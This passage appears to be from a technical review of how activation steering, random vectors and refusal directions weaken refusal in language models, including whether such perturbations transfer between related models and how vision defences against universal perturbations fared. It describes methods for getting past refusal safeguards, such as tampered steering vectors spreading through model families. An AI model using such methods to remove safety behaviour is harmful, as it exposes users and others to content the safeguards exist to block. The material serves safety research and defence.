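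Losing a fifth of the refusal component might be enough to stop the model from refusing requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the loss is almost the same for every random vector. If nothing else mattered, nearly all the vectors would stop the model from refusing the same few requests. Removing a fifth of the refusal component while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged would show how much the loss contributes.

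Curvature in the refusal boundary may also explain why random directions weaken refusal. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has only about 1 percent of its length along any one direction, but √(200/4,096), or 22 percent, within a given 200-dimensional subspace. If the boundary bends towards requests along a few hundred directions, every random push has a sizeable component in those directions. If the boundary bent evenly around most requests, nearly all random vectors should succeed once they were long enough. In the test on a single request, however, no more than 18 percent succeeded in Llama, even with pushes longer than the activation itself. The test doesn't exclude curvature, because the scoring rule lowers the success rate by counting nonsense as safe, but it suggests that any such bending is uneven.

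Korznikov and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the push disturbs the computation that produces refusal. In Llama, random vectors had much less effect when the researchers added them in late layers, after most of that computation was done. This result fits their explanation, but curvature could also explain it. The boundary at any layer depends on everything that later layers compute, so a boundary in an early layer can bend more than one near the output.

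The added vector may also damage the model's representation of the request. Korznikov and colleagues added their vectors to the tokens of both the request and the reply, so a random vector might weaken the separate harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found. If so, the refusal direction would be the wrong place to look for the vector's effect.

General damage to the model seems a less likely explanation. At the strength used for the main experiment, Llama's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam fell by less than one percentage point, and the judge counted only coherent, harmful replies as compliance. But a multiple-choice exam is a weak test of long replies, and refusal could be more fragile than factual knowledge. To check, researchers would have to measure how the same pushes affect other trained habits, such as following a requested format.

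### Steering vectors that do overlap with refusal

Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether their features pointed along the refusal direction. For the 30 most damaging features, the cosine similarity with that direction averaged 0.027, which is about twice the average size for a random direction but still tiny. The signs are more informative than the size, because features that worked by pushing activations along the refusal direction should all have had the same sign. Among the seven most effective features that the researchers list, four had one sign and three had the other.

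An audit of ordinary steering vectors by Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, seems to contradict this. They computed vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering raised the rate of harmful compliance by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. They attribute these shifts to overlap with the refusal direction. Vectors pointing against that direction made the models comply more, while vectors pointing along it made them refuse more, including some harmless requests.

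On plain requests, most shifts were below 15 points. The largest shifts occurred only when the researchers also added wording that discouraged refusal. In the flat model, this wording would bring requests close to the boundary, where a modest push moves many of them across.

Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on compliance. They then used the ablation formula to remove each vector's component along the refusal direction and steered the models again.

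| Model | Correlation between overlap and effect, plain requests | Average reduction in the shift after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −0.82 | 11% |
| Llama 7B | −0.95 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | −0.96 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | −0.78 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | −0.92 | 19% |

The correlations are strong, although each rests on only nine vectors. Yet removing the overlap with the refusal direction left at least three quarters of the average shift in every model, which is surprising if that overlap causes the shifts.

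Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also recreate a refusal component that the vector lacked when it entered the model.

The flat model suggests a simpler explanation. If the measured refusal direction has a cosine similarity of c with the boundary's true normal, and a steering vector affects refusal through its component along that normal, then removing the measured direction from the vector removes only a share c² of the effect. Reductions of 11 to 25 percent correspond to values of c between about 0.33 and 0.5, or angles between 60 and 71 degrees. The correlation would stay strong despite the tilt, because a larger component along the normal also means a larger overlap with the measured direction. This calculation assumes that compliance changes in proportion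 to the push, which is only roughly true. If the explanation is roughly right, a learned direction closer to the normal should repair steering vectors better than a difference of means.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues had much more success with the same operation, but they applied it to vectors built to weaken refusal. The steering vectors in the audit weakened refusal by accident, probably through a broader mixture of directions.

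The audit and the random-direction experiment are compatible because they concern different vectors. Steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy come from contrasts in a model's behaviour and can overlap substantially with refusal, whereas random vectors and most features hardly overlap with it. The audit's effect measure also subtracts the compliance rate under negative steering from the rate under positive steering. Any effect that is the same for both signs cancels out, as the effects of normalisation and symmetric curvature would. The strong correlations therefore show that overlap explains the effects that reverse with the sign, but they can't show that it explains all the others.

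Li and colleagues found that negative steering roughly reversed the effects of positive steering, as expected near a flat boundary. The flat-boundary model seems to work well for vectors with a large component along the boundary's normal. Random vectors are a much harder test of it because they have almost no such component.

### A random direction with almost no effect

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) included a random direction as a control in *Genesis Steering*, a study of which examples make the best refusal vectors. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and on Tülu 3, a chat model built on the same base model, using two sets of 100 harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. These are the compliance rates at increasing strengths of the random direction.

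| Model and requests | No push | Half the largest push | Five sixths | Largest push | Degenerate replies at largest push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, HarmBench | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 34% |
| Tülu, StrongREJECT | 1% | 0% | 6% | 12% | 25% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 11% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 21% |
| Llama, StrongREJECT | 2% | 2% | 3% | 9% | 7% |

At half the largest push, the random direction had no measurable effect. At the same strength, a vector computed from refused and answered requests made Tülu comply with 79 percent of the HarmBench requests and 73 percent of the StrongREJECT requests. The random direction clearly increased compliance only at the largest push, where many replies also broke down into repetition.

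This agrees with the flat model at all but the largest strengths. The vector computed from refusals first worked on the median Tülu request at a little under half the largest push. A typical random direction has only 1/80 of its length along the normal to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the refusal vector points along the normal, a random push would have to be about 80 times as long as the refusal push, which is more than 30 times the largest push. If the refusal vector is tilted 60 degrees from the normal, a random push would still have to be about 16 times the largest.

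Korznikov and colleagues saw a larger effect partly because they tested 1,000 random directions, while Bodin and colleagues tested only one. In the larger experiment, 61 percent of the random directions worked on fewer than five of the 100 requests in Llama. An effect of a few points or less from a single random direction is therefore unsurprising, and the two results conflict less than they first seem to.

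The interventions also differed. Bodin and colleagues pushed only the last token of the request and the tokens of the reply, so the model processed nearly all of the request undisturbed. If random vectors work mainly by damaging the representation of the request, this difference alone would make them much less effective. The strengths are hard to compare because they report theirs in absolute units and don't give the typical length of an activation, so their largest push could have been smaller or larger than 0.75 of that length.

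Scoring can't explain the weaker effect in *Genesis Steering*, because its looser rule should produce higher compliance rates. Its judge counted a reply as compliance if it began to fulfil the request, even partially, whereas Korznikov and colleagues required harmful content. The looser rule may be one reason why Llama complied with 11 percent of the HarmBench requests before any steering. The teams also used different requests, so some of the difference may come from how firmly the models refused them before steering.

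Bodin and colleagues also counted how many requests the model first refused but then complied with at one or more of twelve strengths, without its reply degenerating. With the random direction, this happened for about 12 percent of harmful requests in Tülu and 11 percent in Llama. These figures are much higher than the change at most single strengths because complying at any one of the twelve was enough for a request to count. They probably include judging errors and borderline requests that the model complied with at one strength and refused again at the next.

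The effect was clearer on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama refused 32 percent of them with no direction added, 11 percent with the random direction at moderate strength and 10 percent at a higher strength, and few of its replies were degenerate. Tülu's refusal rate on the same requests hardly changed. So a random direction used as a control can considerably change how often a model refuses borderline requests, even if it seems to have no effect on plainly harmful ones.

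The Llama result is also a weak test of whether adding and subtracting a vector have opposite effects, as they should near a flat boundary. Bodin and colleagues added the random direction on harmless requests and subtracted it on harmful ones. In Llama, adding it weakened refusal, but subtracting it did not visibly strengthen refusal and, at the largest push, increased compliance. That would fit an effect that doesn't depend on the sign, such as curvature or normalisation. However, the two signs were tested on different requests, compliance with the harmful ones was too low for a further drop to be visible, and the pattern comes from a single direction in one of two models.

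## Does a direction found in one model work in another?

Most of the refusal directions described so far were tested in the model they came from. Universal perturbations for images often work on networks other than the one used to compute them, so an attacker can compute a perturbation on their own network and use it against a network they can't inspect. If activation perturbations transferred the same way, a single published vector could weaken refusal in many language models.

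### Thirty-six combinations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks and tested each one on all six. No perturbation changed any pixel value by more than 10. Each row of the table gives one perturbation's fooling rates on the six networks.

| Perturbation from | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
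| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled every other network on at least 53 percent of the images. For several other pairs of networks, the rate was about 40 percent. On average, perturbations fooled the network they came from on 84 percent of images and other networks on 52 percent. Random vectors had fooled CaffeNet on only 10 percent, though the comparison is rough because the perturbations can be up to about twice as long.

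Transfer was strongest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. It also depended on which network the perturbation came from. The perturbation from VGG-16 fooled VGG-F on 63 percent of images, but the one from VGG-F fooled VGG-16 on only 42 percent. A single score for how similar the two networks are can't predict both rates. VGG-F is easier to fool in general, which may explain part of the gap between them.

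### Curved directions in common

The theorem for curved boundaries guarantees a short universal perturbation if the boundary bends towards most images within a shared subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) proposed that this subspace is partly the same in different networks, so one vector can push images across the curved boundaries of several of them.

They first checked this on two small networks, LeNet and NiN. They found the pair of directions, one from each network's subspace, with the smallest angle between them, then the next closest pair, and so on. The first few angles were very small, so the two subspaces nearly shared some directions. For ImageNet, they took a direction from CaffeNet's subspace and plotted slices of VGG-16's boundary along it. In most slices, the boundary bent towards the image.

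This evidence is more limited than the fooling rates. The ImageNet result consists of a few example slices, and the paper doesn't report how often vectors from one network's subspace fool the other. Networks with similar normal vectors would also share universal perturbations, even if their boundaries were flat. The transfer shown in the table is consistent with both explanations.

Both explanations rely on the networks having the same input space. The first number in an image file describes the same pixel for every network, so adding a given vector changes the picture in the same way for all of them. Hidden activations have no such common reference. The 500th entry of an activation in one language model has no particular connection with the 500th entry in another, and if the models differ in width, their activation vectors have different numbers of entries.

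### Same function, different coordinates

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) showed what follows from this with two networks that behave identically.

1. The first network turns an input x into an activation φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed vector called the readout.
2. The second network uses the same activations in different coordinates. For some invertible matrix Q, its activation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its readout is Qᵀw. Its output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)), in which Q cancels, leaving w · φ(x). The two networks therefore give the same output for every input.
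3. Suppose someone adds a perturbation to the input. The perturbed input is just another input, so the outputs still agree. Input perturbations transfer perfectly.
4. Suppose someone instead adds a vector δ to the activations. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second network's output changes by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). This time Q doesn't cancel.

The perturbation has the same effect on both networks only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. This holds for every δ only if the two readouts are identical, and an arbitrary change of coordinates will alter the readout.

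A direction that changes one network's output may have no effect in another network that computes the same output, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the first network has readout (2, 0) and activation (3, 4), which gives an output of 6. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn gives a second network with readout (0, 2) and activation (−4, 3), and its output is also 6. Adding (−1, 0) to the first network's activation lowers its output to 4. Adding the same vector to the second network's activation gives (−5, 3), and the output stays at 6.

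But the second network is no more robust than the first. Rotating (−1, 0) by the same quarter turn gives (0, −1), and adding that vector to the second network's activation lowers its output to 4. Both networks have the same weakness at the same distance, but in different coordinates. So an activation perturbation's failure to transfer is not evidence that the second model is safe.

### How much survives a random rotation?

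Gupta and colleagues also calculated how much of the effect would transfer if Q were a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Suppose δ points along w, the direction in which it has the greatest effect for its length. The transfer ratio R, which is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, then equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like the cosine similarity between two random vectors. For activations with 4,096 entries, its size averages about 0.012, ignoring sign, the same as for random pushes. A copied perturbation therefore typically keeps just over 1 percent of its effect, and half the time that effect is reversed, so a vector meant to weaken refusal would slightly strengthen it.

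Large ratios are extremely unlikely. For activations with H entries, Gupta and colleagues prove that

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

With H = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the chance that a copied perturbation keeps at least a tenth of its effect, in either direction, is at most about 3 in a billion.

Under these assumptions, a copied refusal direction is a random direction in its new model. It should have about as much effect as the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tested, which made two models comply with about 4 percent of harmful requests on average when added at high strength. A small effect from a copied vector is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless random vectors of the same length have a clearly smaller effect.

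Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain why a rotation is a natural starting point for describing how two language models might differ. A model rescales each activation by its length. Stretching one axis of the activation space would change those lengths by different amounts, and adjusting the model's matrices couldn't undo the effect. They prove that, for the simplest common form of rescaling, the only linear coordinate changes that can leave the model's function intact are rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform change of scale.

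This result concerns different ways to write down one model. Separately trained models also compute different functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation. Their calculation shows that activation perturbations can fail to transfer even between models with identical behaviour, but we can't use it to predict the success rate for a particular pair.

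### Ten classifiers and eight language models

Gupta and colleagues then tested trained networks, starting with ten image classifiers of the same design. All ten were trained on CIFAR-10 and reached about 95 percent accuracy. They differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. The researchers computed universal perturbations that push images of one class towards another, some applied to the pixels and others to the activations inside the network.

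The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the original ones, or slightly less well. The activation perturbations transferred far less, and mostly not at all. Making them larger increased their effect on the original network but didn't improve transfer, and computing them on up to seven networks at once didn't noticeably improve it either. Perturbations near the input transferred somewhat better, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that stage.

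This comparison controls for training data, design and accuracy, but it is narrow because each perturbation came from only 20 images of a single class.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used learned continuous prompts, which are short sequences of vectors placed before a request in place of token vectors. Training can set these vectors to any values, so they don't have to correspond to words. The researchers computed prompts to weaken refusal in eight models and tested each prompt on other models with vectors of the same length. The prompts almost never worked on the other models.

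That result calls for some caution. The method's success varied greatly between repeated attempts, even on the original model, which the researchers say limits their conclusions. They also compared it with text-based attacks, which often do transfer, using results from an earlier study of different models. Finally, a learned prompt is added at the model's input and doesn't directly constrain later activations. It is related to the refusal direction, but the researchers didn't copy a refusal direction from one model to another.

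Inputs and activations are harder to separate in models that accept images. Earlier studies had found that image perturbations meant to override safety training rarely transferred between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the adapter, which converts image features into vectors for the language model. Each model learns its own adapter, so a change to the pixels reaches the language model in coordinates that other models don't share. The perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed for CLIP encoders did transfer to vision-language models, but they only had to disrupt the answers, which is probably easier than producing a particular behaviour.

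### When the coordinates match

If mismatched coordinates prevent transfer, activation perturbations should transfer between models that share coordinates. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters on three datasets. They saved a copy every 200 steps up to step 800 during each run, giving 13 versions including the original. Learned prompts transferred consistently between these versions, and many worked as well on other versions as on the one they were learned on.

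To measure how well the coordinates matched, the researchers ran 100 ordinary texts through pairs of models and compared the activations in two ways.

| Measure | Two fine-tuned versions | Two independently built models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | above 0.9 | below 0.05 |
| Centred kernel alignment | above 0.99 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Cosine similarity compares the two models' activations for the same text, entry by entry, so it drops if one model's coordinates rotate. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges the texts relative to one another, so a rotation doesn't affect it. Some independently built pairs scored high on CKA and close to zero on cosine similarity, as the theory predicts for two models with similar geometry in unrelated coordinates.

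The high CKA scores may be partly an artefact, though. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such scores rise by chance when activations have many entries and the sample is small. Here the activations had thousands of entries, and the sample was only 100 texts. The formula Gupta and colleagues print also omits subtracting the average activation. Any large component shared by all the activations would then raise the score, and it could also raise the cosine similarity between fine-tuned versions.

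The successful transfers are better evidence than either score, but they don't show what causes the transfer. Fine-tuned versions have nearly the same weights as well as nearly the same coordinates, so they process a perturbation in almost the same way. The experiment also covered only one small model and fairly short fine-tuning. More extensive retraining could move the refusal direction or add new ones.

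### A weakness can run in a family

Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of a few popular ones. A model adapted for customer service, for example, probably keeps the original's activation directions, so any perturbation that works on the original probably works on the adapted model too. This matters most for steering vectors that people download and apply themselves. If a supplier tampers with a vector for a popular model, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed is possible, the vector may also weaken refusal in models that other developers fine-tuned from that model.

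How much two related models share should depend on when their training diverged. In the small OLMo model that Labunets studied, no effective refusal direction appeared until after instruction training. Two chat models trained from the same base model that learned to refuse separately may therefore have similar coordinates but different refusal directions. Models fine-tuned from the same finished chat model are more likely to share the direction itself. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare these two cases.

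Inheritance can also help defenders. A safety test on one model gives some information about closely related models, and a check for harmful steering vectors might work for a whole family with little adjustment. But repairing the original model doesn't repair the versions that other people have already made from it.

Gupta and colleagues mention randomly shuffling a model's weights as a possible countermeasure. A developer could reorder or rotate the internal coordinates of each release without changing its answers, and vectors from related models would stop working. This would also break harmless steering vectors, and it wouldn't stop an adaptive attack, because anyone with the weights can compute a new direction in the new coordinates.

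### Do larger models converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a serious objection to treating separately trained models as unrelated. It holds that neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Gupta and colleagues themselves point out that, if this is right, a single activation perturbation might eventually work on many models.

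Whether a direction works in another model with similar representations depends on what "similar" means. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity, where the same items are neighbours in both representations, from alignment, where the representations also have the same coordinates. Two maps of a country can agree on every distance even if one has north at the top and the other has east, but moving five centimetres to the right on each map leads to different places. Copying a vector from one model to another requires alignment, whereas the platonic representation hypothesis predicts only similarity.

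Doshi and colleagues used artificial languages to develop their theory for multilingual models. They found that two languages in one model align if the training data contain enough sentences that mix them. This may help explain why one refusal direction works across many languages within a model. Separately trained models have no comparable mixing to align their coordinates.

The evidence for convergence is also weaker than it first seemed. Gröger and colleagues found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Chance similarity rises with the number of entries in an activation. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high match by chance is more likely. To correct for both, they shuffled the inputs so that the paired activations came from different inputs, and measured how much similarity remained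 by chance. After this correction, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Inputs that were neighbours in one model still tended to be neighbours in another, but the distances between them did not match.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies of convergence disagree because they use criteria of different strength. Agreement about neighbours is one of the weakest criteria, so it can't establish the strong convergence that the hypothesis describes. It's also far too weak to show that a perturbation can be copied from one model to another, because copying depends on exact directions.

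Murphy and Brostow found stronger agreement by looking at how activations affect a model's output. For each word, they computed the vector that, when added to a model's activations, most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared how these vectors are arranged in 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. In late layers, models from different families scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The score rose with model size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off, so models seem to stop converging in this way well below the size of current leading models.

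This result is evidence both for and against transfer. The models matched approximately up to a rotation, so their geometry is much more similar than it would be if their coordinates were unrelated. But in the calculation by Gupta and colleagues, an unknown rotation makes a copied vector fail.

### Translating a direction

Someone who knows the rotation between two models can correct for it. In the quarter-turn example, applying the same turn to the perturbation restored its full effect. Murphy and Brostow estimated a rotation between two models from 6,000 words and used it to translate the vectors for 300 other words. They judged each translated vector by its side effects, since a vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely. Across 56 pairings, these side effects correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the target model's own vector. The best general linear map did only slightly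 better. The models were mainly base models, without refusal training, and the vectors stood for single words.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether directions for truthfulness and sentiment can be translated from one model to another. They fitted linear maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral texts, then used the maps to translate two kinds of direction, one for detecting a concept and one for steering the model towards it. The detection directions kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. The steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect, and did worse than the detection directions in 11 of 12 comparisons.

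If the same were true of refusal, monitors would be easier to transfer between models than perturbations. But Sadeghi and Becker treat the difference only as a tendency. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they set in advance, and imperfect maps may account for part of the loss in steering.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (*PRISM*, 2026) and Bosco and Srinivasan (*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, 2026) found that directions linked to refusal or unsafe behaviour can also keep some of their effect when translated from one model to another, though the results are uneven. This doesn't prove that the two models represent refusal in the same way because, as Bosco and Srinivasan point out, a flexible map can construct the target model's own refusal direction instead of carrying one over. A pure rotation is a stricter test because it has much less freedom to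 do this.

Translating a direction from one model to another adds little to what an attacker can do. Fitting the map requires activations from both models for the same inputs, and an attacker who can read and change the target model's activations can compute a direction there directly. An attacker who can only type prompts can't use a direction from an open model, even if they could translate it accurately.

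## How well did defences against universal perturbations work in vision?

A defence that stops a known perturbation may not stop a new one, so a fair test uses an adaptive attack, in which the perturbation is recomputed against the defended network.

### Training on known perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F. They added one of the ten to about half of the training images and trained the network for five more passes over the data. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2 percent, compared with 93.7 percent before retraining. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the fooling rate was 80.0 percent, and no further round brought it below 76.2 percent.

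The shared subspace explains much of this failure. Suppose the vulnerable directions fill 100 dimensions, the size of the subspace that the same team tested on CaffeNet. Ten perturbations span at most ten of those dimensions. Even if retraining made the network safe along all ten, a typical vector in the subspace would still have √(90/100), or about 95 percent, of its length in the other 90. Retraining also moves the decision boundary, which can create new weak directions and may be why the second round didn't improve on the first.

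Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that a network trained on a fixed set of perturbations overfits to them. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) contrasts this approach with ordinary adversarial training, which computes new perturbations as the network changes.

### One worst perturbation instead of many

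Ordinary adversarial training lets an imaginary attacker choose a separate perturbation δᵢ for each image xᵢ. The network's weights w should make the resulting loss, a measure of its error, as small as possible:

minimise over w: average over i of [ max over δᵢ of loss(w, xᵢ + δᵢ) ]

Universal adversarial training allows the attacker only one perturbation δ for all the images:

minimise over w: max over δ of [ average over i of loss(w, xᵢ + δ) ]

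In both cases, no perturbation may exceed size ε. The formulas differ only in the order of the average and the maximum, but the universal requirement is weaker. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can also use the same one for every image, so the ordinary loss is never smaller than the universal loss and can be much larger. If one perturbation fools the network only on photograph A and another only on photograph B, the ordinary attacker succeeds on both and the universal attacker on just one.

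Training against universal perturbations also takes less computation than ordinary adversarial training, which usually searches for a new perturbation for every image in every batch, in several steps. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, kept a single perturbation throughout training and improved it by one step per batch, which only doubled the computation of normal training. A more efficient version updates the weights and the perturbation from the same calculation and takes almost no more computation than normal training.

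Both teams had to cap the loss for each image. Without a cap, the attacker could raise the average loss by making the network extremely confident in a wrong label for a few images without affecting the others, which would produce a poor universal perturbation to train against.

Shafahi and colleagues tested each network with perturbations recomputed for it. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when no pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255.

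| Training | Unperturbed images | Recomputed universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial, one-step search | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial, seven-step search | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal adversarial, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The seven-step version also protects well against universal perturbations, as expected from the inequality between the two losses, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about eight percentage points, compared with less than two for universal training. On ImageNet, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9 to 42.0 percent, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 56.4 to 49.5 percent. For ResNet-101, a larger network, accuracy under attack rose from 7.2 to 74.4 percent.

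### Between the two objectives

As a compromise, Mummadi and colleagues divided each batch into groups of images and computed one shared perturbation per group. With one image per group, this is ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups bring the loss closer to the loss for a universal perturbation without adding computation time.

Robustness was measured as the smallest pixel limit at which a universal perturbation, recomputed for that network, made it misclassify 75 percent of images. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a limit of 14.9 and an accuracy of about 93 percent. Training with groups of 64 raised the limit to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with accuracy reduced to 90 percent. On 200 ImageNet classes, the limit rose from 8.4 to 25.6 while accuracy fell by five points, and people could clearly see perturbations of that size. The true limits could be lower, because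 a search can miss the most effective perturbation.

Mummadi and colleagues found that gaining robustness to universal perturbations meant giving up some robustness to tailored ones. They tested a network that labels every pixel in photographs of streets, and the attacker tried to make it output the labels of a different street.

| Training | Limit for tailored perturbations | Limit for universal perturbations |
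|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 |

The researchers' explanation is that a tailored perturbation can erase the edges of objects in a particular photograph, but a universal one can only add structure because it has to work on photographs the attacker hasn't seen. Shared training mainly makes the network resistant to added structure, so an attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each input may get past a defence that works well against universal ones.

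Attacks have also improved since 2018. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, argue that earlier methods produced weaker perturbations than possible because they optimised against a network with fixed weights. The accuracies that Shafahi and colleagues measured may therefore be too optimistic.

### Training against dominant features

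A newer defence starts from the idea that a universal perturbation acts as a feature strong enough to drown out the photograph. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for signs of this in the hidden layers. They rescaled the activations in a layer into positive shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and computed their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

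The entropy H is log 4, or about 1.39, when four shares are equal, and it approaches 0 as one share approaches 1. Universal perturbations aimed at a chosen label lowered the entropy in deep layers, which suggests that a few features dominated there.

Sun and colleagues then altered ordinary images to lower this entropy and trained the network to label them correctly. The method uses at most 5 percent of the original training data and requires no universal perturbations. Across seven networks, the share of images given the attacker's chosen label fell from 79.4 to 2.8 percent on average, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two percentage points.

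Those perturbations came from the undefended networks. When the researchers recomputed them for six of the repaired networks, the average success rate was 23.6 percent, ranging from 5.8 to 40.9 percent. The defence still helped considerably, but it looked more than eight times as effective against the reused perturbations as against the recomputed ones.

In another test, the attacker knew about the entropy measure and tried to avoid lowering it. The success rate after the repair stayed at about 0.1 percent or less. However, Sun and colleagues seem to have computed these perturbations on the original network. In a harder test, the attacker would also recompute them on the repaired network.

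The method works less well when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Even without being recomputed, such perturbations still changed 30 percent of labels on average after the repair, and 56 percent in VGG-19. They also weren't clearly detectable from VGG-19's entropy.

### Penalising sensitivity

Another approach is to change the network's geometry directly. The Jacobian J of a classifier is a matrix of sensitivities. Each entry describes how much one class score changes when one pixel value rises slightly. A small perturbation v changes the scores by about Jv, so it has little effect if the entries of J are small. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the training objective as

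average over images of [ classification loss + λ‖J(x)‖ ]

where ‖J(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty can move the boundary away from the images. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by 6 points, and the lead shrinks by at most 2 points per unit of distance. The boundary is then about 3 units away. If training halves that slope and preserves the lead, the distance doubles. Halving all the scores would also halve the slope, but it would halve the lead too, so the boundary would not move. The classification loss discourages this shortcut because the loss falls as the lead grows.

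*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) cites the theory of curved boundaries and universal perturbations as one reason for using the penalty. But its main comparison uses three attacks that tailor a perturbation to each image. The penalty improved robustness to these attacks, and combining it with adversarial training helped further. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reports similar benefits against random noise and tailored perturbations.

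These results may not extend to universal perturbations. The Jacobian describes the network very close to an image, but the universal perturbations of 2016 were about forty times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes a label. A network could be insensitive near its training images and much more sensitive further out. The Jacobian also measures only slope. A penalty on second derivatives would address curvature more directly, but would still leave the vulnerability that comes from shared normal vectors. There seems to be little evidence on how well either penalty works against recomputed universal perturbations.

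### Detectors and correctors

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and clean up its input. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, placed a second network, called a rectifier, in front of the classifier and trained it to undo the effect of perturbations. A detector then checked whether the pattern the rectifier had removed from the image looked like a perturbation. If it did, the classifier received the corrected image. Otherwise, it received the original.

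Akhtar and colleagues tested this on a set of images, about half of them perturbed. With the defence, GoogLeNet kept up to 97.5 percent of its normal accuracy on this mixture, compared with a little under 70 percent for an undefended GoogLeNet in a later study. The rectifier had not been trained on the test perturbations, but the researchers had computed them against the classifier alone, without the rectifier. They acknowledged that an attacker who knew the rectifier could mount a stronger attack and recommended keeping it secret. They also expected their detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily.

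The later study, *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019), ran the missing test on the rectifier, though without the detector. An attacker with access to the rectifier's inner workings reached a fooling rate of 87 percent on CaffeNet, close to the 90 percent for the undefended network, by finding perturbations that the rectifier had not learned to remove.

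Borkar and colleagues put their own correctors inside the network. A convolutional network applies many small filters to an image, and the weights of a filter limit how much a perturbation r can disturb its output:

largest disturbance ≤ (sum of the absolute weights) × ‖r‖

They ranked the filters by this sum and trained small correcting units to repair the outputs of the most exposed half, in at most six layers. CaffeNet's accuracy under the original perturbations rose from 10.9 to 54.2 percent, close to its 56.4 percent on unperturbed images. Although the units were trained on perturbations from only one method, they also worked against those from six others.

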